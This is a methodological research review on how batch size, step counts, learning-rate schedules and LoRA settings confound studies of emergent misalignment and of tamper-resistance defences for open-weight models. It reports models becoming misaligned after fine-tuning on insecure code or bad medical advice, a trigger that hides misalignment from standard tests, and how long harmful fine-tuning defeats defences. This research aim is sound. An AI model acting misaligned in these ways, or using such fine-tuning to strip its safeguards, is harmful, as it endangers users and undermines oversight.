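| Study | Training data | Examples | Batch size | Steps in one epoch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Insecure code | 5,400 | 128 | 43 | Varies by model, not listed |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | Harmful answers in three fields | 4,100 | 16 | 257 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Saxena | Bad medical advice | 1,247 | 16 | 78 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Li and colleagues | Insecure code | About 6,000 | Not given | Unknown | 10⁻⁵ |

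In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, an average of 52.1% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 46.5% from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were misaligned after 257 steps. Both models are far below the 200-billion-weight threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein propose. The averages include test prompts of the same kind as the training data, so they don't measure only how far misalignment spreads.

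Saxena reports that between 9.5% and 23.5% of answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model. Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B trained for one epoch (78 steps), but Gemma 3 12B needed three (234 steps). Saxena suggests that Gemma may have stronger built-in alignment. A researcher who had stopped training all three models after 78 steps would probably have reported misalignment only in Qwen and Llama, and might have described Gemma as immune.

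The step count is a confound that may partly explain why Schreiber and Goldstein found only two misaligned models in twelve. The comparison can't refute that figure, because too much else differs between the studies.

The learning rate complicates the comparison most. Saxena's rate was low and fell steadily to zero, so summed over every step of a one-epoch run it comes to only about 0.0004. The sum for *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* is about 0.013, 33 times Saxena's. If Schreiber and Goldstein used a rate of around 10⁻⁴, their 43 steps would give a sum between 0.002 and 0.004, depending on the schedule. That is five to eleven times Saxena's sum from about half as many steps, so by this measure their runs may not have been weak.

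A LoRA setting has the opposite effect. Saxena and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* both used rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides the multiplier on the added matrices by the square root of the rank instead of by the rank. At their rank of 32, this makes the multiplier about 5.7 times larger. Schreiber and Goldstein give the same rank but don't mention this variant. If they used ordinary LoRA, the same change in the added matrices would have had less than a fifth of the effect on the model.

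The tests differ too. Saxena counted every answer that scored below a fixed threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the misalignment that appeared after training on secure code, which for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 22% of completions. Longer training could make both the secure-code model and the model it is compared with more misaligned without changing the difference between them.

Li and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they also used insecure code. They tested four models with 27 to 32 billion weights, including one from the original study of emergent misalignment. The models' average "evilness" score was 27.7 out of 100 on about 2,000 ordinary user prompts, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in models of that size. But Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning and had no control model trained on secure code.

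Readers also can't work out how many steps these models took. Li and colleagues report accumulating gradients over four passes for most of the insecure-code runs, but they don't give the number of examples per pass or the number of GPUs. An epoch on 6,000 examples would take 375 steps with one example on each of four GPUs (a batch size of 16), but only 47 with four examples on each of eight GPUs (a batch size of 128).

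The two studies agree on one model, GPT-OSS-120B. When it was trained on insecure code, Li and colleagues found that its evilness stayed low, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no misalignment with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B. Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's negative results may therefore hold under other training settings.

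### When a few steps are enough

Schreiber and Goldstein's own second experiment is the strongest evidence against a simple step-count explanation. They fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, and all twelve became misaligned. In eleven of them, the last safe checkpoint was between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe checkpoint.

The same was true of small models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed aligned through a full epoch of insecure code, but their last safe checkpoints on medical advice were at steps 3 and 2, respectively. A short run can therefore produce emergent misalignment if the data are potent enough. The dataset largely determines how many steps this takes, and 43 steps were more than enough for medical advice but perhaps too few for insecure code.

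Schreiber and Goldstein think the medical data act faster because bad advice about patients' safety overlaps with the test's subjects, harm and deception, much more than insecure code does. The same medical runs support this idea, because truthfulness is further from the training data and only seven of the twelve models became less truthful. For three of those seven, the last safe checkpoint was at step 32 or later. A researcher who stopped at step 10 would have found misalignment in every model but significant losses of truthfulness in only a few.

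Li and colleagues tested the role of similarity more systematically. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt in the model's internal representations. Closer prompts tended to produce more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also reports that misalignment spreads most readily to prompts that ask for the same kind of task as the training data, such as giving advice.

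The format of the examples also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Format, rather than the number of steps, could therefore explain part of the gap between insecure code and medical advice.

A model that has already learned two kinds of answer can switch between them after very few steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* trained a small language model from scratch on invented sequences of symbols, in which every question had two valid answers. The researchers trained the model to favor one answer and called the other "misaligned". After ten more steps at a batch size of 16, on one task in one setting, the model gave the "misaligned" answer on that task between 84% and 93% of the time, even in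 unrelated settings. Both answers had appeared often in its original training, so the ten steps only had to change which one it gave.

### Defences that hold for a while

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it on harmful data. Researchers have therefore tried to change models before release so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. They usually test such a defence by fine-tuning the protected model for a set number of steps and measuring how harmful it has become. If it still refuses harmful requests, the defence appears to work.

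Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether that appearance lasts. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each protected model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training and gave the unprotected models the same training for comparison.

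In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the end of the runs at the highest learning rate, the defences had made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one scored 0.528.

The 72 outcomes differed widely, however. The smallest increase was 0.022, which could be within the variation between random seeds, since Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on one model, Zephyr-7B. The defended model was less capable than the unprotected version even before the harmful fine-tuning began. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three epochs are a finite budget too, so the defence might still fail later.

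In most of the protected models, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the unprotected ones. Many of the defences therefore failed well before the end of the 3,375 steps. A test that stopped after a few dozen steps could have missed these failures.

Zloczower and colleagues expected this outcome because of how the defences work. They reviewed fifteen and found that each prepares the model for a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run. Once training moves the model beyond what the defence prepared it for, nothing keeps the protection in place. The defender also acts only once, before release, whereas an attacker can choose afterwards how long to train. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested a defence against emergent misalignment that followed the same pattern, working for one epoch and then losing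 its effect.

### The step budget as a variable

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared short and full-strength training more directly. It introduced a common test for open models and their defences, and searched over training settings for each combination of model and attack instead of fixing them in advance. In the main comparison, most defences barely reduced harmfulness.

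Some of those defences had been designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues added a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and much less harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. One of them reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every protected model in this comparison had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

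The same protected model can thus look almost completely safe or almost completely unsafe, depending on the test. Hossain and colleagues changed the amount of harmful data along with the number of steps, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the steps. Zloczower and colleagues kept the data and other settings fixed within each run, so their curves are better evidence of the effect of steps.

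Hossain and colleagues also quote a review by Casper and colleagues (2025), which found that developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test the same kind of defence, the best result is several hundred steps. Differences in learning rate could explain part of this gap, since a defence may survive 10,000 steps at a very low rate and fail within a few hundred at a higher one.

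### From one endpoint to a curve

A finding that no misalignment appeared, or that a defence worked, applies to the training strength that the researchers used. Collecting more answers from the final model makes the finding more precise but doesn't extend it to longer runs. If none of 400 independent answers is misaligned, for example, that model's true rate of misaligned answers is probably below 0.75%, but the rate could be higher after twice as many steps.

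Early results predict later ones poorly. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the control stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew steeply, so a straight line through the first eight steps would have predicted no misalignment.

Researchers can get a better answer by testing the model at several points during training and plotting the results against the number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues take this idea from 2019 advice by Carlini and colleagues on testing image classifiers and other systems against attacks. Carlini's group recommended checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't make attacks more successful, and noted that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

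A curve can also level off merely because the learning rate has become tiny, as in Kim and colleagues' later epochs. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the last quarter of the steps contributes only a sixteenth of the learning-rate sum, or about a fortieth with the common cosine schedule. The learning rate can also be low at the start of a run. Zloczower and colleagues raised it gradually at the start of each run, and they warn that their early checkpoints therefore don't show how little training an attacker with a shorter schedule would need.

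More training doesn't always raise a model's measured harmfulness, which is another reason to measure it during training. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the model lost much of its general ability. Measuring only at the end would have missed the peak. Hossain and colleagues found that training chosen only to maximise harmfulness could cut Qwen3-8B's score on a knowledge test from 59% to 18%, so they count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its abilities. Evaluators therefore need to plot general ability alongside harmfulness.

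Ordinary test prompts can also miss a change that has already happened. Schreiber and Goldstein took copies of Qwen3-235B from before misalignment appeared and gave them system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. Between 43% and 48% of the completions were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. For this model, the "last safe step" was safe only under ordinary prompts. The early copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like the secure-code version.

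Saxena found that when every harmful training example included a particular formatting instruction, at most 1% of the model's answers were misaligned in tests without that instruction, compared with 12.2% to 22.8% in tests with it. Testing at more step counts would not have revealed this, because the standard test left out the instruction.

Schreiber and Goldstein could test whether their two-in-twelve result depends on the step count by continuing to train the ten other models on both kinds of code, to 86 steps and then to 172, without letting the learning rate fall to zero. This would take fairly little compute. If still only two of the twelve models showed emergent misalignment, the claim that most open models resist it when trained on insecure code would be much stronger. If more did, the threshold of 200 billion weights would partly reflect where training stopped. The extra steps would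 repeat the same examples, so a matching run on fresh ones would be needed to rule out repetition as the cause.

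## How should runs be compared and reported?

Two runs with different batch sizes can process the same number of examples or take the same number of optimizer steps, but not both. Researchers commonly match runs by epochs, steps, learning rate summed over steps, loss, or measured change in the model. The right choice depends on the question, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion.

### One pair of runs, matched five ways

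Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples for one epoch, at a batch size of 8 and a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The run takes 125 steps, and its learning-rate sum is 0.0125. The researcher then wants a comparable run at a batch size of 64, where an epoch takes 16 steps.

The table shows how to set up the second run for each kind of match. The last column gives the ratio of a typical weight's movement in the second run to its movement in the first, estimated with the movement formula. The lower figure applies when the examples push the weight in the same direction, and the higher one when gradient noise dominates.

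| Match by | Steps | Epochs | Learning rate | Learning-rate sum | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 16 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0016 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Steps | 125 | 7.8 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0125 | 1 to 2.8 |
| Learning-rate sum | 16 | 1 | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | 0.0125 | 1 to 2.8 |
| Loss | Until the losses agree | Unknown in advance | 10⁻⁴ | Unknown in advance | Unknown in advance |
| Measured change | About 44 to 125 | 2.8 to 7.8 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0044 to 0.0125 | 1 |

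The estimates rely on gradients staying constant, which becomes less realistic as the second run repeats its data. A researcher who matches runs by loss or measured change therefore has to measure the model during training instead of calculating a stopping point in advance.

### Equal epochs or equal steps

A fixed-epoch comparison holds constant the examples, the number of times the model sees each one, and the amount of computation. The number of steps varies, and so does the learning-rate sum unless the researcher adjusts the rate. This comparison suits someone with a fixed dataset who wants to know the effect of changing only the batch size. It can't show whether a difference comes from the number of steps or from the noise in each step.

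A fixed-step comparison gives both runs the same number of updates and, with the same schedule, the same learning-rate sum. The runs differ in the noise in each update and the number of examples processed. This comparison helps show whether less noisy updates have a different effect, but on a small dataset the larger batch also repeats examples more often. In the example, the second run sees each example about eight times. Giving it 8,000 different examples would avoid the repetition, but the two runs would then have different data.

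Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, showed that comparing batch sizes at equal steps gives a different answer from comparing them at equal epochs. In one experiment, they trained small image networks and language models at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each, and recorded the lowest validation error each batch size reached within a given budget. Larger batches did better within a fixed number of steps, probably because they processed more data, and smaller batches did better within a fixed number of epochs, probably because they took more steps.

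On two small image datasets, the differences between batch sizes became very small or disappeared when training continued until the models had almost stopped improving. Much of the apparent effect of batch size therefore came from stopping training early.

A larger batch can match a smaller one in the same number of epochs only if doubling the batch size halves the number of steps the model needs. In the experiments by Shallue and colleagues, this halving stopped at batch sizes anywhere from 16 to 8,192, depending on the task. The optimizer affected the limit too. Masters and Luschi had earlier found that a small image network got worse above a batch size of 16 when the number of epochs was fixed. Shallue and colleagues reproduced that limit with plain gradient descent, but adding a form of momentum raised it to 256.

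They did not test Adam or fine-tune language models. But the reasoning about budgets doesn't depend on the optimizer, and a similar problem has since appeared in LoRA research.

PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA that initialize the added matrices from parts of the original weights instead of from zeros and random values. PiSSA uses the directions in which a weight matrix has its largest effect, and MiLoRA uses those in which it has its smallest. Despite these opposite choices, the PiSSA and MiLoRA papers both reported improvements over plain LoRA, apparently on the same tests.

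Lee and Lee traced the contradiction to batch size. In their one-epoch runs on 100,000 mathematics examples, PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches but lost to it with small ones, even with the learning rate tuned at each batch size. The original MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper, so each paper had tested its method at a batch size that favored it. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Plain LoRA beat both variants when run at its own best batch size.

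Those results come from a fixed-epoch comparison, in which accuracy fell once the batch size passed a certain point. In the 200-step runs, accuracy instead rose with batch size until it levelled off. At a batch size of 512, 200 steps are about one epoch, so that run is nearly the same in both comparisons. A run at a batch size of 16 would take 6,250 steps in the fixed-epoch comparison but 200 in the 200-step comparison, where it would cover about 3% of the data. The large-batch run can therefore look weak or strong depending on which small-batch run it is compared with.

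The same reversal could happen with a safety result. If the two runs on 1,000 examples are matched by epochs, the batch-size-8 run moves a typical weight about 2.8 to 7.8 times as far as the batch-size-64 run, so it would probably weaken refusals more. If they are matched by steps, the batch-size-64 run moves the weight at least as far and also repeats its examples, so it could easily be the less safe of the two.

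### Equal learning-rate sums

Matching the sum of the learning rates over all steps, either by adding steps or by raising the learning rate, gives two runs the same upper limit on how far Adam can move a weight. The runs can still differ in step size, noise and how often they repeat the data. This method is most useful for comparing runs with different schedules, as when Ustaomeroglu and Qu halved the learning rate for their constant-rate runs.

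It overcorrects for batch size when gradients are noisy, because a larger batch uses more of the available movement. *Learning Rate Matters*, by Lee and colleagues, reports accuracy figures that show how much this can affect a conclusion. Its batch sizes of 16 and 128 differ by a factor of eight, like those in the example, and each run lasted one epoch. At a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, plain LoRA reached 11.2% accuracy.

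| Batch-size-128 run | Learning rate | Accuracy | Better batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 7.0% | 16 |
| About √8 times the rate | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 11.4% | About equal |
| Slightly smaller learning-rate sum | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 13.7% | 128 |
| Slightly larger learning-rate sum | 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 15.9% | 128 |

Matching the sums exactly would require eight times the original learning rate, which falls between the last two rows. Depending on how the runs are matched, a researcher could conclude that the smaller batch is better, the larger batch is better, or batch size makes no difference.

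When each run was tuned separately, the best accuracies were 20.0%, 20.5% and 20.3% at batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128, so batch size hardly mattered within that range. Shallue and colleagues recommend tuning separately because tuning at one batch size and using a rule of thumb for the others favours the tuned batch size. Separate tuning is a good way to find the best model, but not to make two runs equally strong.

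Equal sums can also produce different training strengths under different methods. At a batch size of 16, PiSSA led plain LoRA by 4.9 points at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and trailed it by 3.3 points at 1.1×10⁻³. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss. In one model, the loss curved about ten times as sharply at PiSSA's starting point as at plain LoRA's, and PiSSA needed a learning rate about ten times lower. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was typically about 33 times that of full fine-tuning, so the same sum could be moderate for LoRA and destructive for full fine-tuning.

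### Equal loss

A researcher can also stop each run when it reaches a chosen loss. The models then fit the target answers equally well, though they may differ in the number of steps taken and the distance from the original weights. The researcher can then test whether one way of learning a task damages other behaviour more than another.

The training software usually records the loss on the current batch, which fluctuates more at a batch size of 8 than at 64. Computing the loss over the whole training set gives a fairer comparison between runs. Validation loss is less affected by memorization, but it can fall and then rise again, so two runs may have the same validation loss when one has trained too little and the other too much.

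In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the learning-rate schedule could change how misaligned a model becomes without worsening its fit to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using LoRA. Some runs followed a cosine schedule, with or without restarts that raised the rate again, and others raised and lowered the rate in cycles. They then looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest gap in score among these pairs would show how much a different schedule might help.

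The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but only 1.5 to 2.1 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour and about 4 points on 200 ordinary user questions. The gap on the 24 questions was probably mostly noise, even though the model had answered each one 100 times, because collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't make up for having too few questions.

Runs with lower training loss also tended to have worse alignment. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.84 on the 320 questions and about 0.51 on the 200. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

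This result gives some support for matching runs by loss, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and it compares schedules, not batch sizes. It also contrasts with the near-zero correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found between task skill and alignment, possibly because loss can keep falling after a task score has levelled off. Loss can also level off early, as Zhang and colleagues saw in some of their other runs, and it is then little help in distinguishing a short run from a long one.

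Matching runs by loss works best when the model, dataset and training method are all the same. Under those conditions, O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower held-out loss generally produced better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not hold across model families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size, but an automated judge gave their answers lower scores.

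Raw loss isn't comparable between datasets either. O'Neill and colleagues found higher losses on datasets with longer answers, so they compared each run's improvement over the original model instead. The same problem arises when comparing harmful with benign fine-tuning. If both runs stop at a loss of 0.5, one model could have barely started to learn while the other has nearly finished.

Even when two models are trained on the same dataset and reach similar losses, they can differ in how well they keep their earlier abilities. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight models trained with either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimizer. How flat the loss was around the final weights predicted instruction-following better than the loss itself did. The rank correlation with instruction-following was −0.71 for the flatness measure and −0.36 for the loss, so lower values of each went with better instruction-following.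 Eight models is a small sample, but the result is a reason to test other behaviour directly even after matching the losses.

### Equal change in the model

The last option is to compare runs whose weights or outputs have changed by the same amount. The runs may differ in any aspect of training, and the researcher can ask whether equally large changes do equal harm.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They gave five models safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, with and without LoRA, for one or two epochs, at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 6×10⁻⁵. They plotted each model's safety and helpfulness against its average KL divergence per token from the model before fine-tuning. Both scores fell as the divergence grew. Most runs stayed below 0.3, and helpfulness had nearly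 collapsed in every model at around that value.

On such a plot, readers can compare a LoRA run with a full fine-tuning run even though their learning rates aren't directly comparable. At equal divergence, though, the larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness than the smaller ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that networks with equal accuracy could forget very different amounts, which is a reason to match runs by divergence instead of task performance. In their image experiment, several sets of labels counted as correct, so a network could reach full accuracy in different ways. Training on two arbitrary sets of labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the results fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. They then worked out which fully correct labels would change the network's outputs least, and training on those labels caused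 less forgetting than any other method they tried.

A report that uses KL divergence has to give its direction as well as the prompts used to measure it. When a model's probability of refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 nats from the original model to the fine-tuned one, but 0.51 nats in the opposite direction. Two papers could therefore report figures that differ by more than a third for the same change.

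Weight distance can be measured without choosing prompts. For LoRA, the researcher has to measure the product of the two added matrices times their multiplier, because this is the change applied to the model. Adding up the changes in the separate matrices gives a different number, since many pairs of matrices have the same product. Weight distance also includes random movement, so it may make a small-batch run look stronger than it is.

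Matching models by their divergence on the safety test's own harmful requests can make the comparison circular, because the matched models are likely to refuse about equally often, whatever their batch sizes. Researchers can avoid this by measuring divergence on the training task's prompts, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, or on a separate set of ordinary requests.

Matching runs by measured change can help explain the effect of batch size, but it may also remove the effect that matters in practice. Someone who cuts the batch size from 64 to 8 without changing the learning rate may still get a less safe model, so a fixed-epoch comparison is the better guide to their risk.

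Researchers who save both models at regular intervals during training can compare them at equal steps, equal loss and equal KL divergence without training again. If these comparisons give different results, researchers can use them to see which differences between the runs matter.

### What a report needs

Few papers give readers enough information to make these comparisons. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate. Only one tuned both learning rate and batch size and compared methods across ranks. Many of the papers that tuned settings reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered the best range for each method.

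The next table lists what a fine-tuning report needs and whether readers can work out each item if it is missing.

| Item | Can readers derive it? |
|---|---|
| Training examples after splitting | Yes, from the full dataset size and the number held out |
| Batch size | Yes, from examples per device, accumulated passes and devices |
| Those three factors | No, because many combinations give the same batch size |
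| Total optimizer steps | Only roughly, from examples, batch size and epochs |
| Epochs | Roughly, from steps, batch size and examples |
| Peak learning rate, warm-up and schedule | No |
| Learning-rate sum | Yes, from steps, peak learning rate, warm-up and schedule |
| Adam's β₁, β₂ and ε, weight decay and gradient clipping | No |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA, with rank, multiplier and trained layers | No |
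| Number format of the weights | No |
| Random seeds and the spread between them | No |
| Results at several checkpoints | No |

The total number of steps is worth copying from the training log even when a formula seems to give it. Readers can also multiply it by the batch size to get the number of examples the run processed.

For LoRA, the rank alone is a poor guide to the strength of a run, because the software usually multiplies the added matrices by a setting called alpha, divided by the rank. With alpha at 32, the multiplier is 4 at a rank of 8 but only 0.25 at a rank of 128. At a rank of 64 and the same alpha, it is 0.5 with ordinary LoRA and 4 with the rank-stabilised variant. If a paper lists only that rank and alpha, readers can't tell which of these two multipliers was used, and they differ by a factor of eight.

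A report needs only a few checkpoints. Testing the example run at steps 8, 16, 32, 64 and 125 would be enough to see whether its behaviour was still changing. For each checkpoint, the report also needs to give the number of test questions and the number of answers per question, because increasing each one reduces a different kind of error.

All of this takes only a few lines. For the example run, a complete description of the training might read as follows:

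> We trained on 1,000 examples after holding out 100. The batch size was 8 (4 examples per device on 2 GPUs, with 1 pass per optimizer step), and we took 125 optimizer steps without packing. We used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, no warm-up, β₁ 0.9, β₂ 0.999, ε 10⁻⁸, weight decay 0.01 and no gradient clipping. We applied ordinary LoRA to all linear layers, with rank 32, alpha 32 and adapter weights in 32-bit format. We ran three seeds.

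### Reconstructing a run from three numbers

The description "100 examples, 5 epochs, learning rate 5×10⁻⁵" omits the batch size, so it fits several different experiments. Guan and colleagues used these settings at several batch sizes, and He and colleagues used them at a batch size of 20 on selected Alpaca examples.

The next table shows the runs consistent with the description, assuming that the software keeps partial batches and that the learning rate is either constant or falls linearly to zero.

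| Batch size | Steps | Learning-rate sum, constant rate | Learning-rate sum, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 65 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.0013 | 0.00065 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00028 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.00025 | 0.00015 |

The number of steps can vary by a factor of 100, and the learning-rate sum by a factor of about 167. A warm-up would widen the range. If the learning rate rises by a tenth of its peak at each of the first ten steps, the five-step run ends at half the peak rate, and its learning-rate sum is 0.000075.

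If gradients are noisy, the distance the weights move varies less than the sum does. At a constant learning rate, a weight that every example pushes in the same direction moves 100 times as far at a batch size of 1 as at 100. If s²/g² is 99, about what one would expect from examples that share nothing, a weight still moves ten times as far.

The batch size is the most useful missing number. Once readers know it, the choice between these two schedules changes the sum by at most a factor of two. Knowing the schedule but not the batch size still leaves a range of about 80 to 100. Published code can supply the batch size if it includes the exact launch command, but a script's default may not be the one used, and the number of GPUs is often set elsewhere.

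Some hosted fine-tuning services set the batch size and return only the final model, which can make a full report impossible. Researchers can still report the date, the exact model name, the number of examples and epochs, and any settings or step counts the service shows. If the batch size is unknown, they can give a range for the number of steps, from the number of epochs to the number of epochs times the number of examples. A learning rate given as a multiple of the service's default, such as the 0.03 that Schreiber and Goldstein used for GPT-4o, can be compared within that service but not with other models.

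### If the result is robust

A finding that holds in ten varied runs is better evidence than one from a single, perfectly documented run. This partly supports the objection that a result worth believing shouldn't depend on the batch size or schedule, and so shouldn't need a long list of settings.

Readers can't judge robustness without knowing which settings the researchers tried. Ten runs with batch sizes from 8 to 64 may look varied, but if the researchers adjusted the learning rate each time so that the weights moved equally far, all ten tested about the same fine-tuning strength. Ten runs at one batch size that differ only in random seed show even less about robustness. The PiSSA and MiLoRA papers each reported gains that depended on the batch size, but neither varied it enough to reveal this.

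The effect of training settings also depends on what is measured. In O'Neill and colleagues' sweep, batch size and learning rate each explained at most 7% of the variation in final loss, while the choice of dataset explained 56% to 87%. But in the same study's eight-epoch runs, a change of schedule sharply reduced instruction-following with almost no change in loss. A later reader may care about a behaviour that the original researchers never measured, and will need the settings to know how strong the training was.
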